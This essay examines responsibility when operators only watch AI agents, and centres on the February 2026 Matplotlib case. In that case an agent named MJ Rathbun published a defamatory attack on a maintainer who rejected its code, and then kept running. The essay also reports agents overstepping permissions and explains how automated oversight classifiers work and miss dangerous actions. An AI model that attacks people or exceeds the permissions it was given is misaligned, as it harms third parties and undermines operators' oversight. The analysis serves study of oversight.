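# Who is responsible when an operator watches an AI agent but does not approve its actions

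## What it means to watch an agent without approving its actions

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, such as publishing a post, placing an order, changing a program's code or sending an email. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it accounts and permissions, and keeps it running. Some operators use pre-approval, which means the agent must ask before each action takes effect. Others start the agent and never check on it. Under watch-only oversight, which falls between these two, actions take effect without anyone's approval, but a human can see them and can stop the agent or undo some of what it did. Coding tools now encourage this kind of oversight. For example, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a change by the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent now runs each step past an automated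 check instead of asking its user.

Responsibility is hard to assign when such an agent does harm. Its operator did not choose the harmful act or agree to it, but gave the agent the means to do it and may have had the screen open when it happened. Courts and legislatures have decided little about AI agents specifically, so lawyers mostly rely on older law about employees, machines and carelessness. Scholars disagree about how far that law applies to AI agents.

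### One post, from set-up to aftermath

Suppose a food writer uses an agent to help run her restaurant blog. She gives it the blog's password and a search tool. While going through the settings, she leaves off the one that would make the agent ask before it publishes. She has now given the agent a standing permission, a general authorisation given in advance for actions nobody yet knows about. She then tells it to produce two frank reviews a week.

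On Thursday night the agent finds a complaint on a forum and drafts a review falsely stating that a named restaurant owner forged a hygiene certificate. The agent publishes it at 3:10 a.m., and the writer gets a notification within the same minute, but she is asleep. She reads the notification at eight, by which time several hundred people have seen the review and one has copied it elsewhere. She can delete the post, correct it, leave it up or defend it.

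| Stage | Pre-approval | Watch-only oversight | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Operator makes the agent ask before publishing | Operator grants standing permission, keeps a view and a stop control | Operator grants standing permission |
| Instruction | "Two reviews a week, be frank" | The same | The same |
| Choice of action | Agent proposes this review | Agent settles on this review | Agent settles on this review |
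| Execution | Only after a human accepts | At once, or after a delay during which a human can veto | At once |
| Notice to the human | Before publication | Before, during or after publication | None, or too late to matter |
| Chance to stop or undo | Human says no and nothing appears | Human vetoes, stops the agent or deletes the post, if quick enough | No working chance |
| Aftermath | A human accepted this review | A human permitted reviews and may have seen this one | A human permitted reviews |

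Most of the difficulty in assigning responsibility comes from the bottom row. Under pre-approval, a person decided on the specific post that caused the harm. Under watch-only oversight, the operator made a decision about posts in general on Monday and then said nothing about this one. Her silence could mean that she read the review and liked it, read it and didn't care, or never looked at it.

How much her silence counts against her depends partly on the intervention window, the time between when a human could notice an action and when nobody can any longer prevent or undo its effect. Her window opened at 3:10, at least in principle. When it closed depends on which effect is meant. At eight she could still take the page down, but several hundred people had already seen it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be reversed depends on how the tool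 works and how difficult a rollback is in practice, not on who authorised the action. An operator who turns off approval for both saving drafts and sending emails therefore takes on two very different risks, even though the change in settings is the same.

Oversight can also vary between an agent's actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns: approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation triggers, where the agent runs freely until it meets a warning sign such as sensitive data or an irreversible step. Builders can set these per task and per tool. The food writer's agent might have to ask before spending money but be able to publish without asking. So whether an agent was supervised usually depends on which action is in question.

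### In the loop, on the loop, and Sheridan's scale

People have argued about this middle position for decades, mostly in relation to other machines, and the best-known vocabulary comes from weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by human involvement. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out* of the loop, it acts without human input. The US Defense Department called the on-the-loop kind a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" (Human Rights Watch, 2013). An operator who watches an AI agent without approving its actions is on the loop in the same sense.

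A finer instrument is older still. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying the remote control of underwater vehicles when they laid out ten steps from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is pre-approval. Steps six and seven frame the watch-only zone:

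- At step six the computer will act by itself, but first gives the human a limited time to veto.
- At step seven the computer acts and then necessarily informs the human.

Both count as "on the loop", but the operator's inaction has a different effect in each. If the blog had held every review for an hour before publishing, the writer's inaction would have let the harm begin. Because it didn't, her inaction could only let the harm continue. An agent that writes its activity to a file nobody opens is roughly at step eight, where the computer informs the human only on request. This barely counts as watch-only oversight, because the operator can still see what the agent does.

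Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the scale because a single line from human to machine implies that every gain in automation reduces human control, when good design can provide plenty of both. He also quotes Sheridan's own later surprise that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman's criticism seems right for agents. Two blogs could run equally automatic agents, one with a delay and a working delete button and the other with neither, and their operators would be in very different positions. The levels describe when a human can intervene, but they are a poor measure of how effective that intervention can be.

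People now use "human in the loop" more loosely than they once did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three traditions that the phrase has come to combine. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human must authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses serve as training material. A company that promises a human in the loop may therefore be promising someone who approves actions, someone who watches, or someone who supplies data.

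Recent governance proposals accept that humans will not go back to approving every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this impossible as chains of actions grow longer. It recommends a mixture of approval checkpoints, on-the-loop monitoring, batch review (a human goes through many actions together) and AI-assisted oversight. Developers should build these means of oversight, and deployers, who are operators in the sense used here, should choose among them according to risk and reversibility. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a five-level scale for organisations. At the middle level, "eyes on", an agent may act without human approval only if the action is reversible or comes with some means of mitigation. The false review shows how much this rule leaves open, since deleting the page reverses the publication but may not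 undo the accusation.

### Five roles, and two meanings of "operator"

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the scale that researchers now apply most directly to AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to run without its user, and it names each level after the user's remaining role. At the first level the user is an *operator*, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work at any time. A *consultant* lets the agent lead and gives preferences and direction when asked. The last two roles, approver and observer, are the ones relevant to watch-only oversight.

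The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot proceed alone because of a failure, a missing password, or a consequential action that needs sign-off. In Feng and colleagues' running example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Before the work starts, the user can list which actions require approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent shows its plan but does not invite comments on it. It picks its own sources and datasets, asks for credentials when it reaches a locked page, and checks the format of the final report before writing it. Actions that are not on the list go ahead while the approver watches, so if nobody listed publishing, the agent can publish a false review without asking. Feng and colleagues ask how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to raise.

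An *observer* gets activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The agent works around obstacles by itself, and the user can neither give it input nor change its course. Feng and colleagues call this level fully autonomous, though an observer who reads the logs and can reach the switch still has limited watch-only oversight. The switch would stop the food writer's agent from publishing a second review, but she could delete the first only through the blog host.

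Feng and colleagues use "operator" for the most hands-on of their five user roles. Here, an operator is whoever sets up the agent and keeps it running, and that person may only observe. The food writer is an operator in this sense but far from one in Feng's.

Real products spread across these levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Browser agents were at the top two levels. Five of the 30 agents offered some "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop them, while four documented none even though they ran autonomously. With some business products, the only option was to stop every agent at once. The review covered only documents and included no tests of the agents, so some may have undocumented stop buttons, but these are not much help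 to an operator who cannot find them.

### The parties

Disputes over an unapproved action often involve five parties: the operator, the user, the developer, the platform and an injured third party. The user, who gives the agent a particular request, is often also the operator, as on the food blog, but a shop may operate an agent that thousands of customers use. The developer built the model or the agent software, and may be two companies. The platform is the service where the action takes effect, here the blog host, and it has its own rules and can delete content. The injured third party, here the restaurant owner, agreed to nothing. Contracts between the others will rarely help him, since *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that contractual duties run between the contracting parties and reach outsiders only in very limited cases.

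The agent is not a sixth responsible party. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, and that most philosophers deny that AI systems are moral agents. They deny it too, because such a system cannot choose not to act as it does. Companies, however, can owe duties and be liable. Any inquiry therefore has to look at people and institutions, each of which may have seen only part of what happened. For example, Staufer and colleagues describe a business agent built on HubSpot's Breeze product as made jointly by HubSpot and its customer. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

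### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

The restaurant owner who asks who is responsible is asking several questions at once, because different people can be responsible in different senses. Porter and colleagues distinguish these senses with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

The test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. One such set for the review's appearance consists of the forum rumour, a model that treated the rumour as fact, the instruction to be frank, the password, and the setting that let the agent publish unasked. Without the password, the other conditions would not suffice, so the writer is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the developer. The writer's being asleep is not a cause of the review's appearance, because the notification came only when the review was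 posted. But if the review is still up at noon, her failure to delete it is a cause of its still being there.

Causing a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Porter and colleagues also require that the person could practically have chosen otherwise, was not acting in ignorance, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For blame in the full sense, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care we expect of one another. At 3:10 the writer had no control over this particular review, so any blame for its appearance has to rest on her conduct on Monday and what she could have foreseen then about a frank agent with a password. The case against her changes from eight o'clock, when she had both knowledge and control.

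Whether she had a duty to watch is a separate question. Porter and colleagues think a duty attached to someone's role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other tasks. A duty to watch an agent can be unachievable, since nobody can watch all night. It can also conflict with other tasks, because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, agents make one person both the user, who wants the job done, and the overseer, who ought to slow it down.

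Who must pay is a question of law. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. Someone can therefore be very careless with an agent and owe nothing because, by luck, no one was hurt. By contrast, under vicarious liability an employer must pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation among the necessary conditions of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work, allows that a person can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The two are consistent if an employer can be liable for harm that only the employee caused. It is much less clear who, if anyone, takes the employee's place when the wrong comes from software.

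*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates culpability from the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others, which applies even to people who have done nothing blameworthy. Public bodies also owe explanations to a public forum. The paper also describes an active responsibility to see that the systems one designs, controls or uses do not damage other people's rights and interests. Of the responsibilities it describes, this is the closest to a duty to take the post down. The food writer can explain her settings and her instruction, but not why the model treated a forum complaint as established fact. The developer may not be able to explain that either. The blog host can remove the page without explaining anything.

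## The Matplotlib case: an agent attacks a maintainer while its operator looks on

In February 2026 a real agent acted much like the food writer's agent. Its operator had given it a blog and told it to answer people by itself, and it used the blog to attack a named person. The operator came forward anonymously six days later and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand.

The agent went by MJ Rathbun. It had an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to one another's projects, and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. The account was created on 31 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident* (2026), so it was ten days old when the incident began.

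### From a rejected code change to a public attack

Matplotlib is a library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Volunteers maintain it. They had received so many poor contributions written with AI that they adopted a rule, which one of them, Scott Shambaugh, describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Any new code needs a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change. (This is yet another use of that phrase: the human here vouches for the code.)

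During the night of 10 to 11 February, the agent proposed a change to Matplotlib that replaced one function for combining arrays of numbers with another in three places. By the agent's own measurements, this cut the time for an operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The task was labelled "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) notes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a link post that borrows Shambaugh's title. Projects use that label for work suited to newcomers. Shambaugh closed the request, writing that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". He did not say whether the code was good.

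About 30 minutes later, according to DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, the agent commented under the closed request with a link to a new post on its blog. The post was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's name in the title. The agent had gone through his past contributions and found that Matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It cited this as proof of hypocrisy, since its own 36% speed-up had been rejected. It attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom". It had also searched the internet for personal information about him, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact.

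In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent reported that it had researched "the target" with GitHub's command-line tool, written the attack, uploaded it and linked to it. It also reported deleting its first comment and posting it again because the web address was wrong. It planned to monitor whether Shambaugh responded and perhaps appeal to the other maintainers. Some of this fits what other people saw. For example, DeepakNess and Willison quote the agent's comment with two different addresses, as one would expect if the agent had posted it twice. The post doesn't mention an operator, but that proves little, since a language model wrote it after the event and may have left things out.

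Longterm Wiki records that the agent then apologised in a post whose URL contains the date 11 February and the words "truce and lessons". The attack stayed online, and the agent kept running and proposing changes to other projects. By 12 February Shambaugh had published his own account and was asking whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

Nobody did for several days. Meanwhile Robert Lehmann, who had answered a call for help with forensics, showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. The timeline, which Shambaugh published in a follow-up, shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in, and someone could have noticed and switched the agent off during the remaining 51 hours.

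### The operator's account

The operator's statement appeared on the agent's own blog. Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era* reports that the statement seems genuine because its author had access to the agent's GitHub account, and that the author did not respond to *MIT Technology Review*. That access shows that the author controlled the account but is not evidence that the rest of the story is true.

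In another post, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh quotes the statement at length. The operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could help with open-source scientific software by finding bugs, fixing them and proposing the fixes. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine isolated from the operator's personal data. The operator switched it among models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing.

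Much of the agent's work ran on a schedule that the operator had told it to create and manage itself, with tasks for checking mentions, finding projects, proposing code and responding to comments. The operator also told it to blog frequently. "This way I could just read what it was doing", the operator explains, instead of getting messages. The blog was also how the agent reached the public, so anyone monitoring the agent through it would have learned of the attack no earlier than the public did.

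The agent also sent its operator messages. When it reported a comment or a mention, the operator "usually" replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". This gave the agent standing permission to answer strangers and, if it kept the instruction, taught it to stop reporting such things. The operator doesn't say whether the agent reported Shambaugh's rejection in the half hour before it retaliated. That is a serious gap, because if the agent did report it and got the usual reply, the operator had a chance to step in and passed it up without looking.

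After the attack, the agent passed on the negative reactions to its operator, who claims to have said only "you should act more professional". In a GitHub comment, the agent wrote that it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and to stop wasting effort on arguments. Shambaugh advises against relying heavily on this comment, because in it the agent also named itself as the one who deployed it. Both versions place the correction after the attack, and neither includes an instruction to take the post down.

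One assertion in the operator's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, contradicts the rest. The operator denies instructing the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile, then writes: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", then denies reviewing the post before publication, with no punctuation between the three assertions. Taken literally, the middle one is an admission. The operator probably meant "did not tell", because the assertion sits between two denials, the operator elsewhere describes telling the agent to respond however it wanted, and the statement has many other typing errors. Still, anyone who relies on the statement as a denial is relying on a guess about what the operator meant there.

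The operator apologised to Shambaugh "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you", as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement, the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

### Who wrote the personality file?

An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a text file called SOUL.md, which it reads at the start of each session. The standard template includes "You are not a chatbot. You are becoming someone", according to The Decoder's article *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. MJ Rathbun's version, which the operator published, begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The file also includes instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and not "stand down" when right.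 Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it forbids being an asshole and leaking private material, while allowing everything else.

The file contains no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it is. People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, a contrived prompt that gets around its safety training, but he found no sign of one.

Either the operator or the agent could have written any line in the file, because the template invites the agent to revise it as it learns. The operator claims not to know when two of the more combative entries, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed. The agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the operator thinks it may have picked things up there. Shambaugh finds many lines typical of AI writing, but others look human to him, especially "Your a scientific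 programming God!" and the one containing "1st ammendment". That misspelling is awkward for the operator because it appears in the free-speech entry, whose origin the operator cannot explain.

The file also instructs the agent to tell its user whenever it changes the file. If the agent followed this instruction, the operator heard about each edit. If it didn't, the operator could still have seen the edits by opening the file.

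The agent also published a copy, in a post called *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*. It matches the operator's copy except that the last several lines are missing. The operator could post to the same blog, which makes the match weaker confirmation. The agent wrote about the text's authorship: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that it wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives 20% to the operator having directed the attack, or having seen it coming and approved it, and 5% to a human having posed as an agent. These figures are his own judgement, and he offers no calculation for them. Although he was the target, he thinks it most likely that nobody ordered the attack.

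Shambaugh's evidence that the agent acted autonomously starts with the timing. The code request, the attack and the apology all fall within the 59 hours, and the agent produced posts of around 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have researched and written them. The posts contain invented facts and read like AI prose, while the operator's statement rambles and is full of spelling mistakes. The operator's apostrophes are curly, as if pasted from a word processor, and the agent's are straight. The blog and the GitHub history predate the quarrel. He also doubts that a troll would have apologised and then attacked nobody else.

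Most of this is good evidence that software wrote and posted the text, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. An operator can type one sentence to an agent and then leave it alone, and the activity record will look the same as if the agent had acted unprompted. The case against the second explanation therefore rests mainly on the operator's denial, the lack of an obvious motive, and how well the attack fits the personality file. Shambaugh also thinks that leaving the attack up after the apology suggests an absent operator. But by the operator's own account, the agent was reporting the backlash and getting replies, so the operator was present for at least part of the time.

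The 20% explanation rests on what outsiders cannot check. The operator is anonymous, waited six days, and may have made up the file and the account of what happened. The operator could also have messaged the agent during the 59 hours. The motive may have been attention or money. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists. If this explanation is right, a human chose or approved the attack, so the case is not an example of watch-only oversight.

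For the remaining 5%, Shambaugh points out that no such attack by an agent had happened before. He also cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. It is unclear whether that figure includes people who only prompted their agents. If it does, some of it would support the second explanation instead.

Other observers were less willing to say whether the agent acted on its own. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that prompting one to do it is trivial. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, about a news story on the case, concluded that the information online could not settle whether MJ Rathbun was acting alone or was an agent at all. The operator's messages to the agent and dated versions of the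 personality file would answer most of these questions, but outsiders have activity records only from GitHub.

Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines of the file, the agent added others, and the operator loosely monitored the result. He believes the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it once the story went viral. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account had gone inactive by the time Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) covered the story on 21 February. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record, so the attack stayed there partly by his choice.

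Even if the 75% explanation is correct, the agent made only some of the decisions that led to the attack and kept it online.

| Decision | Who made it | How well outsiders know this |
|---|---|---|
| Personality file | The operator, the agent, or both | Poorly. Some lines look human, but no dated versions are public |
| Publishing rights | The operator | Well. The operator admits telling the agent to run a blog, and the agent plainly could post to it |
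| Topic: attacking Shambaugh | Probably the agent | Uncertain. The operator denies ordering it, apart from the sentence with the missing "not" |
| Text | Almost certainly a language model | Fairly well, from its speed and style. Which provider's model wrote it is unknown |
| Publication | Probably the agent, under its standing permission | Uncertain. Only the operator's word supports the claim that no human reviewed it |
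| Leaving the post up | The agent when it apologised, and the operator from whenever they learned of the post | Fairly well that the operator learned of it within six days, but not on which day |
| Shutdown | Presumably the operator | Moderately. Shambaugh asked for it and the account went quiet, but no record shows who switched the agent off |

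## What a watching operator can notice and stop

MJ Rathbun's operator had 51 hours in which to switch the agent off after it attacked Shambaugh. Many harmful actions leave a watcher only seconds. Either way, the watcher has to notice the action, recognise that it is harmful, and stop or undo it before its effect becomes permanent. The chance of prevention is the product of three probabilities:

P(prevent) = P(notice) × P(recognise as harmful, given notice) × P(stop in time, given recognition)

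Each factor applies only to the cases that passed the one before, since a watcher cannot recognise a harm they have not noticed. One low factor therefore keeps the result low. If the chance of stopping in time is 1%, even a watcher who notices and recognises every harm prevents only one in a hundred. The formula assumes the watcher wants to prevent the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the backlash and left the attack up, and a higher chance of noticing, recognising or stopping it in time would not have changed that.

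### An email, a blog post and a payment

Suppose an operator checks her agent's activity list once an hour. She permanently overlooks one entry in five, and she recognises the harm in half of the harmful entries she reads. With these invented numbers, the first two factors are 0.8 and 0.5. The third depends on the intervention window. If a harmful action is equally likely to happen at any moment between two checks, and she reacts at once, a 15-minute window gives her a 0.25 chance of checking in time.

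In this example, the mail program holds each email for 30 seconds before sending it. A reader copies the blog post after 15 minutes, which puts it beyond the operator's control. The payment leaves the account 24 hours after the agent schedules it.

| Action | Window | Chance of stopping in time, hourly looks | Harm prevented, hourly looks | Harm prevented, looks every ten minutes | Harm prevented, hourly looks, nine in ten harms recognised |
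|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | 30 seconds | 0.8% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Blog post | 15 minutes | 25% | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| Scheduled payment | 24 hours | 100% | 40% | 40% | 72% |

With the same attention, she prevents 40% of the harmful payments but only 0.3% of the harmful emails. Looking more often would let her stop many of the harmful blog posts. It wouldn't help with payments, because she already has plenty of time to stop those and misses them by overlooking or misjudging the entry. A clearer display, such as one that marks payees she has never paid before, would help her catch more of them. Neither change would prevent many more harmful emails. Holding the agent's outgoing mail for an hour would raise the 0.3% to 40% without requiring her to look more often, but the agent would then take an hour to answer anyone.

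The factors affect one another. An operator who looks six times as often may read each entry less carefully, and nobody looks while asleep. The food writer's review went up at 3:10, and she saw the notification at eight. For a post published at a random moment in a gap that long, the 10% in the table falls to about 2%.

### Why attention fails

An operator who watches for long will probably notice fewer than four entries in five. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report the rare jumps of twice the usual length. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

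Automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated system over other evidence, also affects what operators notice. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and did worse at monitoring than those without it. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot guide instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, including people who had seen the robot malfunction.

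Htin also attributes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 partly to vigilance decrement, because the pilots failed to check the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. A single accident has too many causes to prove this, but the crash is consistent with the experiments. Htin argues more broadly that supervisors learn to disengage from a system that usually works, so they are least ready on the rare occasions when it fails.

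People who watch agents have a harder task than Mackworth's volunteers in one respect, because an agent that oversteps its instructions usually looks as if it is doing its job. A double jump of the pointer was unmistakable once the volunteers saw it.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic published a direct test of human approval in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

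The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout. The testers' decline resembles Mackworth's result, but clicking "approve" fifty times also builds a habit, and the study cannot separate habit from fading vigilance.

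The automated check let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused six of those, about 5%. Adding a human to the check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that people are poor at catching what the software misses, which is increasingly their job under watch-only oversight.

The study tested approving, though, which is a different task from watching. The prompt showed testers the command and waited for an answer, so they could hardly have had a better chance to notice it, and they could stop it at any point until they clicked. An operator watching a scrolling list has neither advantage. With the same attention, she would do worse than 13.6%. But she might pay closer attention, because she has not just clicked through fifty prompts. No group in the study only watched, so the results don't show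 which effect is larger.

There are other reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, and it published the results when it announced that the check would become the default.

Its figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't show they are careless, since an attentive person would also approve 97% if that many of the commands were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many of those rejections are probably about preference rather than danger, but people who reject that many plans are evidently reading them. A plan also shows what a whole series of actions is for,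 so a person's limited attention is better used on reviewing a plan than on checking one more command in a long series.

Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

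### Automated checks in place of the human

In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of this procedure. Actions that only read files run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them later. Most other actions, including web requests and commands to the operating system, go to the classifier. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision.

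The second pass prevents most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked only 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the first pass missed 6.6% and the full check missed 17%. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 30%. The later 89% from the tester study is similar, but it comes from planted commands meant to be clearly dangerous.

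In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a classifier can treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the request does not mention. The classifier has to determine how far a standing permission extends, and an operator and an injured party are likely to argue about the same question afterwards.

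The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. A version that included the explanations and the results of earlier actions did worse on cases where the agent overstepped. Human watchers often rely on the agent's own explanations. MJ Rathbun's operator, for instance, followed the agent by reading the blog posts it wrote about itself.

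Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar check at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Their classifier can open files before deciding, since a command that runs a script is only as safe as the script. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption for the user. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions got through. Both companies' systems return the reason for a block to the agent, which can then try something safer without involving the user. An operator may therefore never learn that her agent attempted something dangerous. Anthropic's system involves the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

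The main advantage of an automated check is that it acts before the time to intervene starts running out. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. To stop it, a human watcher would have had to read the command and realise that the site was public before the upload finished.

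Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless someone had already chosen another setting. On 22 October, the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow within a week. A user on these plans who never opens the settings now watches the agent's actions instead of approving them. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

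Many users had stopped approving actions before then. By June 2026, 62% had at some point turned off permission prompts, either entirely or for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Users who had made bypassing their own default kept that setting, although Claude Code might offer once to switch them to auto mode.

### Is watching a better use of attention?

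Anthropic thinks experienced users are right to approve fewer actions by hand. Its usage study from February 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

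This is plausible, and the tester study somewhat supports the idea that approving every step wastes attention. But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of good watching. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent. If people interrupted only in sessions with the prompts off, doubling the share of those sessions would roughly double the interruption rate even if nobody became more watchful. The observed rise, from 5% to 9%, is about that size, though the comparison is rough because the interruption rate counts turns, not sessions.

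The reasons people gave for interrupting also mostly concerned getting the work done. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the study did not count harms prevented or missed.

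The experienced users may also have been different from the start, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, also notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may simply be people getting round to adjusting their settings.

Watching is easiest when the agent works in short bursts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to follow from start to finish. By January 2026, however, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, well past the point when Mackworth's volunteers started to miss things. Human oversight also fell as tasks got harder. The Decoder reports that, among actions through Anthropic's public programming interface, 87% of those on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67%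 on complex ones.

The agent partly makes up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, though only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. An operator who waits for these questions is much like the participants with the flight aid, who missed what the aid failed to flag.

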